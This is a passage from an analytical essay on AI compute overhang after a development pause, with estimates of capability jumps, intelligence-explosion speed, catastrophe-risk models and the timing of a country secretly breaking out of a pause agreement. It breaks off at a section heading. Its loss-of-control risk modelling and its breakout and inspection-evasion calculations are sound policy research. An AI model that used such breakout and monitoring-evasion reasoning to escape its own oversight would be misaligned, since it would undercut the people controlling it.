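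Where the rules let companies buy chips, the chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year, or about 98-fold over the pause. The annual rate is close to the current one. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and its *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold for the latest year's growth in total capacity. Suppose also that the cap starts at the size of the largest training run so far and that the compute available for a single run grows in step with the chip stock.

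If the cap stays fixed and developers use new methods, legal models improve during the pause as much as they would have with 16 times the compute. Lifting the cap then lets developers take advantage of the 98-fold growth in chips.

If the rules keep both model capability and the chip stock from growing during the pause, the jump when it ends comes only from the 16-fold gain in efficiency.

The jump is largest if the pause holds capability fixed while companies keep buying chips. The gains from better algorithms and more chips then multiply, so about 1,500 times as much effective compute is available when the pause ends.

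A factor of 1,500 sounds enormous, but effective compute also grows by large factors in ordinary years. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold, and

years of ordinary growth = log(size of jump) / log(12)

| Rules during the pause | Gain during the pause | Released at the end | Years of ordinary growth released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap, new methods in use, chips growing | 16× | 98× | 1.8 |
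| Capability held still, chips frozen | none | 16× | 1.1 |
| Capability held still, chips growing | none | 1,500× | 2.9 |

The fourfold figure for annual growth in training compute is slightly below Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models, which is about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. Using fivefold would shorten all three results by about 8%. Fourfold seems a better guide to the next few years because growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023, and Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

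Other work gives similar conversions. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, so a thousandfold gain equals about three years of progress. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* equates a thousandfold gain with one full GPT generation. On that scale, the 1,500-fold jump is slightly more than one generation, the 98-fold jump is about two-thirds of one, and the 16-fold jump is about two-fifths. These conversions rely on much the same historical data on compute and efficiency, so their agreement doesn't confirm the underlying rates.

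### A cap far below existing models

The fixed-cap result depends on how high the cap is set. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, which is 500 times the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. That treaty would let people keep using models trained before it.

After five years under such a limit, a 16-fold gain in efficiency would bring the best newly trained legal model up to an effective compute of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a thirtieth of what Grok 4 had. The strongest model in use would therefore still be an old one, no better than when the limit began. When the cap ended, a developer could scale up a run of the old maximum size with 98 times the chips and methods 16 times as efficient. The effective compute of the best available model would then jump by the full factor of 1,500, as it would if the rules had held capability fixed.

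So new methods reduce the eventual jump only if legal training stays close to the frontier. Under a much lower cap, five years of improvement may only be enough to match models that already exist. But a low cap also keeps new and more dangerous models from arriving during the pause, so this is not necessarily a reason to raise it.

### What changes the size

The size of the jump depends more on the guess that a pause halves the pace of research than on the exact pace without a pause. If research continues at full speed, efficiency rises 243-fold in five years instead of 16-fold. If efficiency would have grown tenfold a year without a cap, research at half speed raises it 316-fold over the same period. That gain would have to be compared with ordinary growth of 40-fold a year.

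| Growth in efficiency without a cap, and effect of the pause | Gain from methods in five years | Jump with a fixed cap and growing chips | Jump with capability held still and chips frozen | Jump with capability held still and growing chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year, halved | 16× | 1.8 years | 1.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 3× a year, not slowed | 243× | 1.8 years | 2.2 years | 4.1 years |
| 10× a year, halved | 316× | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 2.8 years |
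| 10× a year, not slowed | 100,000× | 1.2 years | 3.1 years | 4.4 years |

The 316-fold gain is 20 times the 16-fold one, yet it lengthens the jump by only about half a year with frozen chips and slightly shortens it with growing chips. This is because research at half speed always accumulates two and a half years of progress in methods over five years. A faster rate increases the gain from each of those years, but it also increases the gain from the ordinary years used to measure the jump.

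A broader measure of progress would give an answer close to the one in the tenfold row, because it would raise both the yearly rate and the size of the jump. *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research* counts more kinds of improvement and finds that recent progress is equivalent to compute growing about 45-fold a year. At that rate, the 1,500-fold jump would equal less than two years of progress. But some of the extra improvements would also accumulate during a pause, so the jump would be larger than 1,500-fold.

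The halving is most plausible if the number of chips is frozen. If the rules limit only large training runs and companies keep buying chips, experiment compute keeps growing, and the 243-fold case is the better guess. A pause that held capability still would then release about four years of ordinary growth when it ended, instead of three.

Research could even go faster under a cap than without one. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggested that frontier developers neglect efficiency because they are busy trying to get any benefit from the largest amount of compute available. A limit would push them to look for more efficient methods, some of which might still work once compute was plentiful again. *Cruxes for overhang* itself is sceptical, because laboratories already had every reason to look for methods they could find easily, and staff who build larger training runs can't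 easily switch to inventing algorithms. This objection is strong for a single company in normal times, but weaker for an industry that has lost its main way of improving its products and has years to find another.

AI Impacts also gives a reason to expect a smaller jump. Progress in AI brings in revenue, investors, talented staff and better research tools, which help produce more progress. A pause interrupts these feedback loops. Companies seem unlikely to increase their chip stock 98-fold over five years if their models never got better, unless demand for existing models grew enormously. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would rise 7.6-fold over the pause. The jump with capability held still would then be about 120-fold, or 1.9 years of ordinary growth.

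A limit on pretraining loss falls between a fixed cap and a full hold on capability. Larsen and colleagues note that it would create somewhat less overhang than a cap on general capabilities, because developers could keep improving post-training. If half of a 16-fold gain in methods, measured logarithmically, reached users through post-training, the pause would store up a fourfold gain instead of a 16-fold one.

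Scale-dependent gains would instead make the jump larger. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the advantage of modern methods over old ones rose from 6.3-fold to 26-fold when compute increased 30-fold. If a pause produced another change as important as the transformer, and its advantage grew with scale at the same rate, a 98-fold increase in compute would add a further factor of almost seven. Measured against the old methods, effective compute would then rise about 660-fold when a fixed cap was lifted, equivalent to 2.6 years of growth. This is an extreme case, since the experiments covered the most important changes of a decade.

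### What delays the release

All these figures describe what becomes possible on the day the rules end. Companies would still need time to train the models.

The largest training runs usually take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites. gw's account of OpenAI's year is the closest thing to a real case of an overhang being released. About five or six months passed between Spud, the model that drew on two years of accumulated research, and the base model that gw believes is behind GPT-6.2 Astra. On the two lines that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to OpenAI's record, half a year at the new pace lowered pretraining loss as much as three and a half years at the old one. If gw is right, a backlog of a couple of years is released over months. But one company's record is weak evidence, and part of the speed-up may have come from AI doing the research.

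OpenAI's engineers had also been training large models all along. After a five-year pause, nobody would have experience with runs at the new scale, and AI Impacts argues that such experience matters. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the same team had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, though the post gives no estimate of how much better. The truth is somewhere between two extremes that the post describes. In one, a developer with enough money can turn any amount of compute into a correspondingly capable model. In the other, compute far beyond that of any past run is almost useless.

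A developer with 98 times the old compute could scale up training in two steps of roughly tenfold each. The two runs would take six to eight months in total, at three to four months each, plus time to study the first run and fix problems. If chips had been frozen, the largest possible run would be no bigger than those from before the pause, so the team could skip the intermediate step. The smallest of the three jumps might therefore also happen fastest.

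Some of the stored methods wouldn't work. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones as the main uncertainty about rapid progress through software. This matters just as much for the end of a pause, when companies would be choosing from five years of methods that had worked only in small experiments. If half of the 16-fold gain, in logarithmic terms, failed to carry over, the 1,500-fold jump would shrink to about 390-fold, or 2.4 years of ordinary growth. Finding out which half had failed would take further training runs. The problem is worst where the rules had forbidden new methods, because under a fixed cap companies would at least have used them in products for years.

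Larger runs also need more data. Since the Chinchilla study, the standard advice has been to increase model size and training text in about equal proportion, so a run with 98 times the compute needs about ten times the text. Companies could prepare for this during the pause, because collecting and filtering text takes little training compute. AI Impacts points out that capable models can generate useful data themselves, and that chatbots collect it from their users. If the rules had kept capability from rising, those sources would have improved less.

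The chips might also be in the wrong place or in use for something else. In Larsen and Dean's sample figures, an imaginary company cuts the share of its compute for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Reversing this would give researchers 3.4 times as much compute without any construction. If training runs grew in proportion, that would be worth about half a year of ordinary growth. But the company would have to withdraw most of the capacity its customers relied on, and doing so quickly would have a great commercial cost.

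Chips that serve customers can be spread over many sites, while the largest training runs have tended to use very large sites. The record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If a cap had stopped companies from building bigger sites, a 98-fold increase at that pace would take almost four years. This is an upper limit, because developers can split a training run between sites and would probably start building before the pause ended.

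These delays spread a jump out but don't make it harmless. If the 1,500-fold release took one year and ordinary growth continued alongside it, AI would make about four years' progress in that year. With frozen chips and a 16-fold release, it would make about two years' progress.

### When more compute also speeds up research

The estimates so far assume that progress returns to 12-fold a year once the stored gain has been released. That is reasonable while people do most of the research. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that when AI systems do most of it, more compute means both more AI researchers and more experiments running in parallel. A one-off gain in compute then also speeds up later progress.

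The number of AI agents available to do research could grow considerably faster than the chip stock. According to *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that pace lasted for five years, capacity to run agents would grow about 2,000-fold while computing capacity grew 98-fold.

Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought in July 2026, estimates how much a pause could speed up a later software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI methods and the better systems that result improve them faster still. The post criticises Plan A, the US–Chinese deal that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends. The deal would hold software still from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. Davidson estimates that if the deal failed in 2033, an explosion would run 25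 times as fast as it would have without it, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If the deal failed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times as fast and could take as little as a day.

In Plan A, the world's compute grows by 0.7 powers of ten a year until 2033, which makes about 100-fold over three years. Growth continues at that rate for one more year and then slows to about 0.2 powers of ten a year, adding roughly another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast (5 × 5) after the growth to 2033, and about 625 times as fast after the growth to 2040.

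The fivefold estimate is the weak point, because the calculation raises any error in it to the fourth power by 2040. It is roughly consistent with the survey-based figures in the AI Futures Model, which imply that ten times the experiment compute multiplies research effort by 2.5 and ten times the labour multiplies it by about 1.7. If compute supplies both the experiments and the researchers, the two factors multiply to about 4.3, which would make the explosion 19 times as fast in 2033 and about 350 times as fast in 2040. If extra AI researchers added nothing, it would be about 6 times as fast in 2033 and 39 times as fast in 2040. All of these numbers are extrapolated from what researchers said about much smaller changes.

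The chip stock in the five-year example also grows about 100-fold, so on Davidson's assumption the example would end like the 2033 case. Freezing the chip stock instead of letting it grow changes the size of the jump by less than two years, but changes the speed of progress afterwards by up to 25-fold. Frozen chips could still speed up research by running better models, but there would be no additional chips for running AI researchers and experiments.

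This matters only if AI can do most of the research by the time the pause ends, or soon after. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect that ability in 2027, so after a pause that began today, even a jump worth one year of growth could be enough to reach it. Davidson adds that if a shortage of compute for experiments was the only thing preventing an explosion, the extra compute could cause one that would otherwise never have happened.

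Methods discovered but not used during a pause make the jump larger. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and a joint authority decides which are too dangerous to use. Davidson argues that a party that broke the deal could use all the banned techniques almost instantly. This is most plausible for techniques that improve how existing models run or work together. New training methods would still need a training run, but with 100 times the compute, a run of the old size could finish in days.

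Research needs more than compute, however, and some steps have to happen one after another. If a project needs ten week-long experiments, and researchers need the result of each to design the next, it takes ten weeks however many experiments they can run at once. More chips may shorten each experiment, but only up to a point, because training is also a series of steps that each depend on the last. To finish a year of research in a day, AI systems would have to avoid nearly every such delay, and they would have no time to learn from experience whether their shortcuts worked.

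Serial time weakens the 2040 estimate much more than the 2033 one. Suppose that 5% of the work in a year-long explosion, or about 18 days, can't be shortened. Doing the rest 25 times as fast, as in the 2033 estimate, would reduce the year to 32 days instead of 15, and doing it 625 times as fast, as in the 2040 estimate, would reduce it to 19 days instead of 14 hours. The extra hundredfold of compute between 2033 and 2040 would then save less than two weeks. An explosion that lasts a month would still leave governments very little time to react.

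## Whether catching up would cancel the benefit of the delay

A month-long explosion is a reason to end a pause carefully, but it doesn't show that pausing was a mistake. *Against argument from overhang risk*, a LessWrong post, argues that people who raise the overhang objection often don't make clear whether they think a pause would do harm or just help less than expected. A pause helps less if AI later catches up with where it would have been anyway. It does harm only if this later, faster progress is more dangerous than progress at the normal pace, and the extra danger outweighs the benefit of the delay.

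### Resuming or catching up

Zach Stein-Perlman's post on overhang for AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens when a pause ends. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind where it would have been. In the other, developers bring AI back to the level it would have reached without the pause as soon as the rules allow. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between, but doesn't know where.

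In the previous section's five-year example, catching up also cancels only part of the delay. If the rules hold capability still while companies keep buying chips, the jump is worth 2.9 years of ordinary growth, so AI ends up 2.1 years behind where it would have been. With frozen chips, it ends up 3.9 years behind. The delay also varies by capability. In the first case, models slightly better than those at the start of the pause arrive five years late, and only models beyond the jump arrive 2.1 years late. To catch up completely, developers would need effective compute to keep growing 12-fold a year throughout the pause.

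Stein-Perlman suggests imagining a model trained in 2018 with GPT-4's compute. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute accounts for most of GPT-4's ability, and a developer can catch up by using more chips. If it would have been much worse, the difference must come from methods and experience. Methods that improve threefold a year improve by a factor of about 80 in four years. Researchers would keep finding better methods under a cap on training runs, so this part of the difference would shrink during a pause. The cap would, however, deprive developers of practice with large runs and of the revenue, talent and data that better models bring in. Those losses are the main reason to expect AI to stay behind where it would have been without the pause.

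Stein-Perlman notes that frightening capabilities might also turn the public or governments against AI. Progress without a pause might then slow, which would leave less progress to catch up on after a pause.

*Against argument from overhang risk* treats a shortage of chips as strong evidence against a sudden jump after a pause. A commenter replied, much as Belrose had argued, that chips would keep improving during the pause, though they wouldn't if it also froze chip production.

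### Precedents in other technologies

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Jeffrey Heninger searched 21 case studies and a database of 135 entries, several hundred graphs in all, for historical examples of overhang. Heninger wanted cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, stopped a technology's progress while an important input kept improving, and progress was then unusually fast until it returned to its old trend.

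The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, because the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and there was little further progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first took the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. Progress then stopped again before speeds had quite reached the pre-war trend. Few people put serious money into the record, so nobody hurried to try a jet engine.

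Optical fibre looks even more like an overhang on a graph, since its capacity stalled and then returned fully to trend. But the stall had an internal cause, because the next generation of cable needed three new techniques to work at the same time. Progress in particle accelerators also stalled whenever physicists exhausted one design and sped up when they found another.

Of the cases Heninger examined, only Prohibition was a full ban that was later fully reversed. Manufacturing improved in the United States while alcohol was illegal from 1920 to 1933, so brewers and distillers might have come back with much lower costs. Heninger found no usable cost data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

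Readers proposed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s, when the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships, as an example of overhang. American designers got better performance from ships within the weight limits, much as AI developers would get more from permitted compute, and aircraft improved rapidly. The United States then built aircraft carriers very quickly during World War II. Heninger found tonnage figures that seem to show an overhang for the American navy, perhaps for the Italian one, and for no other great power. However, some of the figures are wrong by a factor of ten, and the size of a navy mostly reflects government spending. A war with Japan would have led the United States to build many carriers with or without the treaty.

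Heninger concluded that catch-up growth after a pause is at least uncommon, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace, if governments lifted the ban at all. One reason is that governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions. After scientists paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974, the 1975 Asilomar conference replaced the moratorium with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the pause. Investors and researchers also leave a field when a ban makes its future doubtful, and researchers are slow to return. Finally, AI developers buy a large share of the world's advanced chips, so banning their work would also slow progress in chips, whereas jet engine makers never depended on racing drivers.

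Bans tend to persist, which is a good reason to doubt that an overhang will ever be released, but this does not affect what would happen if one were. A compute cap would reduce investment less than the total ban on capability progress that Heninger had in mind, because companies could still sell access to existing models and improve them within the limit. A reader of AI Impacts also suggested that in many technologies the bottleneck is research on the technology itself, which a ban stops, whereas in AI it may be compute, which keeps getting cheaper.

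None of these cases involves researchers who could test ideas at a small scale for years but couldn't build anything large. OpenAI's two years without bigger pretraining runs come closer, if gw's account is right, and progress afterwards was much faster than before. So the historical record is weak evidence against algorithmic overhang, and better evidence that governments seldom lift restrictions all at once.

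### The danger of waiting and the danger of advancing

If AI does catch up, at least in part, the economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a way to work out whether that makes a pause harmful. Gan models a single developer during the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. Without regulation, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research.

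Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. It has two parts. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, so it adds up for as long as people keep using the model. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it adds up with each gain in capability. If F is capability, h(F) the state hazard per month and k(F) the step hazard per unit of capability, then without any safety research:

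total hazard = ∫ h(F) × (months per unit of capability) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

If the total hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39. Speed appears only in the first integral. A developer that moves faster spends less time with each dangerous model, but in this accounting the danger from the steps stays the same.

If the developer stops for 12 months while its compute keeps growing and nobody learns anything about safety, the pause adds a year of state hazard from its existing model. When development resumes, the developer has four times the compute and starts at twice the speed it would have had at that capability level without the pause. It therefore spends less time with each later model, which reduces the state hazard from those models. Whether the pause lowers the risk depends on which effect is larger.

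| Start of the 12-month pause | End of the period | Hazard added by waiting | Hazard saved afterwards | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | month 18 | none | none | 75% |
| Month 0 | month 23.2 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Month 12.8 | month 27.6 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 75% |
| Month 16 | month 29.0 | 1.05 | 0.22 | 89% |

Gan reports the hazards for the earliest pause and the break-even date of month 12.8, and the other numbers follow from the same equations. The risk a pause avoids changes little with its starting date, but the risk added by waiting rises steeply because models become more dangerous. By month 12.8, a month with the current model carries nearly ten times the state hazard it did at the start.

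Catching up is what makes the early pause worthwhile here. If the compute stock were frozen, a pause in which nobody learned anything would only add a year of exposure. The result also depends on danger being concentrated among the most capable models. In Gan's calibration, three quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability range, which the developer crosses faster after a pause. If every model were equally dangerous per month, any such pause would raise the risk, because the whole period would last longer. The overall risk of 75% matters much less, because a lower figure would shrink the risk added and the risk avoided in the same proportion and leave the break-even date unchanged.

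In Gan's model, only compute builds up during the pause. Like extra chips, better training methods found during the pause would shorten the time spent at each later level. But developers under a fixed cap would already be using those methods, so waiting would probably become more dangerous as the pause went on, and the break-even date would move earlier.

### When speed itself adds danger

The early-pause result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. A developer that moves twice as fast then faces twice the step hazard each month for half as many months, so the total is unchanged. The assumption makes sense if each new experiment carries the same independent risk whenever it takes place.

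Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar reasoning to technology in general. Faster development shortens the time a civilisation spends at each dangerous level, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. In the 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, because standing still isn't safe once any risky technology exists.

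The overhang objection, however, is that faster progress adds extra risk because it leaves people less time to learn from weaker systems. In Gan's terms, step hazard rises more than proportionally with speed. Gan, citing Trammell and Aschenbrenner, accepts that in that case a faster catch-up could add risk.

Gan doesn't put a number on this, but it can be estimated from the model's equations. If step hazard rises with the square of speed, and its total at normal speed is unchanged, a developer moving twice as fast faces four times the step hazard each month for half as many months, so each step becomes twice as dangerous. The 12-month pause at the start then raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 78% instead of lowering it to 70%. The pause becomes harmful when the exponent exceeds about 1.6, but nobody has measured the real exponent.

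A larger overhang makes the exponent far more important. Davidson estimates that if a deal failed in 2033, AI would advance 25 times as fast as it otherwise would. If step hazard is proportional to speed, this acceleration nearly eliminates state hazard and halves the total hazard. If step hazard rises with the square of speed, every step becomes 25 times as dangerous, and the total hazard goes from 1.39 to more than 17. Safety researchers would have to remove over 90% of that hazard to bring the risk back down to 75%.

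### What researchers learn during the delay

Few people would propose a pause in which nobody learned anything. In another of Gan's cases, the developer moves its research compute into safety work for the 12 months. Researchers keep what they learn, which reduces the hazard of every later model. In the calibration, a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and the extra compute makes researchers learn 2.16 times as fast.

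| Chance of catastrophe after an early 12-month pause | Step hazard proportional to speed | Step hazard rising with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything | 70% | 78% |
| Research compute goes to safety | 20% | 24% |

The right-hand column extends Gan's model as described above. Without a pause, the chance is 75% in every case. Learning changes the result by at least 50 percentage points, while the effect of speed changes it by less than ten. Even with the square law, this pause would break even if safety research were only about a twentieth as productive as assumed.

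In Gan's model, catching up still raises the risk, from 15% if the developer returns to its old pace after the pause to 20% if it uses all its new compute. The slower pace gives safety researchers more months between one level of capability and the next. Because the developer's stock of compute would have quadrupled, it could keep to the old pace with an eighth of that stock, compared with the half it used before.

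All of this depends on the 8.3% figure, which Gan calls the paper's central unknown. Gan chose it, rather than measuring it, so that a year's pause would reproduce the AI Futures Project's judgement that good regulation would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Because the model is built on the assumption that time helps, it can't be evidence that time helps. It does show how small the benefit of extra time could be for a short, early pause to still be worthwhile.

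A year of safety research may also be worth more later. AI Impacts argues that safety research gains most from time spent close to dangerous capability, when researchers have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of the danger. In the five-year example with growing chips, researchers gain five years with the old models but lose 2.9 years with the models in the jump. The pause is then a loss for safety research if a year with the later models is worth more than about 1.7 years with the old ones. With frozen chips, that threshold rises to 4.5 years.

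This is an argument for pausing later, and Gan tests it. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, it is still best to pause at the start. If half of what researchers learn about early models also stops being useful for the last ones, the best date moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then gains only about three percentage points over an immediate pause. These results suggest that the growing danger of the models already in use cancels much of the benefit of studying better ones. The comparisons leave out the overhang because they assume that the developer returns to its old pace after the pause.

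### How long a delay is worth having

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers delay from the point of view of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths, so waiting is worthwhile only while the risk from AI is falling quickly enough. For most of the parameter values Bostrom tries, the best delay is either zero or a few years. For many of them, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, for example by creating a compute overhang.

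This calculation subtracts the risk added by overhang from the risk removed by safety research. Suppose a year of delay lets researchers cut the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points, but the faster advance afterwards adds back one and a half. The net reduction is then one and a half points. Bostrom assumes that about 2.5% of people would otherwise die each year, so unless the risk from AI is already high, that reduction doesn't justify the delay.

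Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, would reach the opposite answer with the same numbers. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses an annual death rate of 0.75% and, for civilisation as a whole, a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. A delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, which Carlsmith thinks would be quite easy for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Carlsmith mentions overhang only briefly, as one way a pause could harm a society that hasn't adapted to the progress accumulated during it. The disagreement with Bostrom is mostly about how much harm waiting does and how much future generations count, and it would remain if overhang didn't exist.

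Short pauses do best on both views, and they also build up the least overhang. At the rates in the five-year example, six months of research at half speed would improve training efficiency only about 1.3-fold. However, Bostrom would want a pause to begin when AI systems can already do most of the research. A large backlog of methods might then build up within a few months, unless the rules also stopped the systems from doing that research.

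Matthew Barnett worried that a pause meant to be short might not stay short. Everyone can foresee a jump in capabilities when the pause ends, and the jump grows the longer the pause lasts, so governments may keep extending it. Heninger takes the persistence of bans as a reason to worry less about overhang, but Barnett sees that persistence as the harm itself, since people would lose the benefits of AI for decades.

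One reply is to end the pause when developers have met some condition, such as convincingly demonstrating that they can control the next generation of models, instead of on a fixed date. If the condition is a good one, the AI that arrives in the jump is less dangerous, however quickly it arrives. Carlsmith goes further and rejects the idea of a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged, preferring rules that would require developers to meet a safety standard before each new stage. These rules would also cover the stages developers could reach immediately with stored-up chips and methods, so nobody could legally use the whole overhang at once.

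Such rules must last until developers meet the standard, and better training methods make the rules harder to maintain every year. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, and that those years would be the most valuable for safety research. After that, the chips outside the coalition's control would be enough to train increasingly capable models.

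## A country or company breaking out while the pause holds

A breakout happens when a country outside the coalition, or a member that stops complying, resumes forbidden development while the others still comply. That party has the whole overhang of stored-up chips and methods to itself, and it chooses how fast to use them. If it acts in secret, the others find out late or not at all. When governments instead end a pause by agreement, everyone can use the chips and methods from the same day, and the rules can release them in steps.

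### Breakout time

The term breakout time comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. The Iran deal of 2015 aimed to keep it at a year or more. For AI, it is the time between a party's decision to break the rules and the point at which it has a system the others can no longer answer. Part of that time goes on training:

training time = operations needed with old methods / (chips × speed per chip × gain in efficiency)

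Suppose training the dangerous system would take 10^28 FLOP with the methods known when the pause began, about 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. A party with 500,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40% of their peak speed, would need 19 months. Twice as many chips would halve that time. With the original 500,000, the 16-fold efficiency gain from better methods in the five-year example would cut the 19 months to about five weeks. Research, preparation and failed runs would add to all of these times.

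Chips and methods are interchangeable in this formula, but a published method shortens breakout time for anyone who can read it, while a new chip shortens it only for the chip's holder.

### How long a rival needs to catch up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the single-developer model of the previous section to two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower improves through its own research, which speeds up as its compute grows, and through diffusion, the knowledge that reaches it from the leader:

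follower's progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

In the calibration δ is 10.6%, so diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month. At the start it supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn from it, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own, slower research. If that research has a constant speed a and the initial gap is G, the follower catches up after

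T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. This is why a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The 12 months is an input, though. Gan took it from the forecasters behind Plan A and worked backwards to the share that diffusion must supply.

If both countries agree to stop capability research but keep adding chips, with compute doubling every six months, the gap between their models stays the same while both comply. But the later the follower starts cheating, the more chips it has, and the less time it then needs to reach the leader's frozen level.

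| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch up | Detection rate needed to deter it (findings per month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

The detection rate needed to deter cheating depends on how much a country values each outcome. Gan sets keeping the deal at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret breakout at 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the race. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5. The less time the follower needs, the more intensively inspectors must search to have that chance.

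Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race. In the example, that sum pays for monitoring that produces 0.056 findings a month, which deters cheating only while catching up takes at least 6.89 months. Catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, the two countries would not voluntarily keep the agreement going, even though nobody has cheated.

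Cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if both countries commit to the same safety research and can verify it, because this makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, when less time remains in the planned 36-month pause than cheating would take. If the leader needs two months to restart development, cooperation ends earlier, at month 10.9.

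Growth in compute drives these dates, but they also depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration, and no evidence guides the values of the payoffs. Deterrence at this level is also weak, because a country that cheats anyway succeeds about two times in three. The model counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the leader's frozen level. In the calibration, however, a leader that waited out the whole pause and then restarted would still be first to build AI that outperforms the best human experts, at month 39.6. The dates therefore matter only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

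The threat to restart may not be believable either. In the underlying scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an estimated 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than join it. After about six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

There is less time to detect cheating when rivals are closely matched. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up if it starts cheating on the first day of the pause. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for at the baseline cost.

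### What continued efficiency research does to the clock

The agreement in Gan's model stops all capability research, so only chips build up. If research on training efficiency continued, cooperation would fail sooner. A method that halves the compute needed for a result lets a cheater run twice as many experiments, so in the model it should have roughly the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

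Compute in the main example quadruples every year. Gan also reports a case in which it doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year. That is equivalent to the original growth in chips combined with a fourfold yearly gain from methods, and it moves the last date from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The approximate dates below extend these two results.

| Yearly growth in chips | Yearly growth in efficiency | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
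|---|---|---|
| 4× | none | 18.9 |
| 4× | 1.7× (threefold, with the pace halved by the pause) | about 14 |
| 4× | 3× | about 12 |
| 4× | 4× | 10.9 |
| none | 3× | about 24 |
| none | none | no limit from this cause |

Freezing chips would therefore not stop breakout from getting easier. If methods improved threefold a year, it would get easier about four-fifths as fast as in Gan's example. These figures probably understate the effect, because they include only the reduction in the cost of experiments. A country that could use several years' worth of unused methods in its first illegal training run would also start from a higher level of capability. However, better AI might make monitoring cheaper.

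All this assumes that the compliant country is not allowed to use the new methods. Under a fixed cap, everyone can use them, so the leader improves too. But countries that train with the same compute and the same published methods should end up about equal, so one that cheats is ahead from the first day. The agreement then holds only if the cheating country needs a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. In Gan's calculations, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if the decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, and never starts if it is six months.

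### A small secret project

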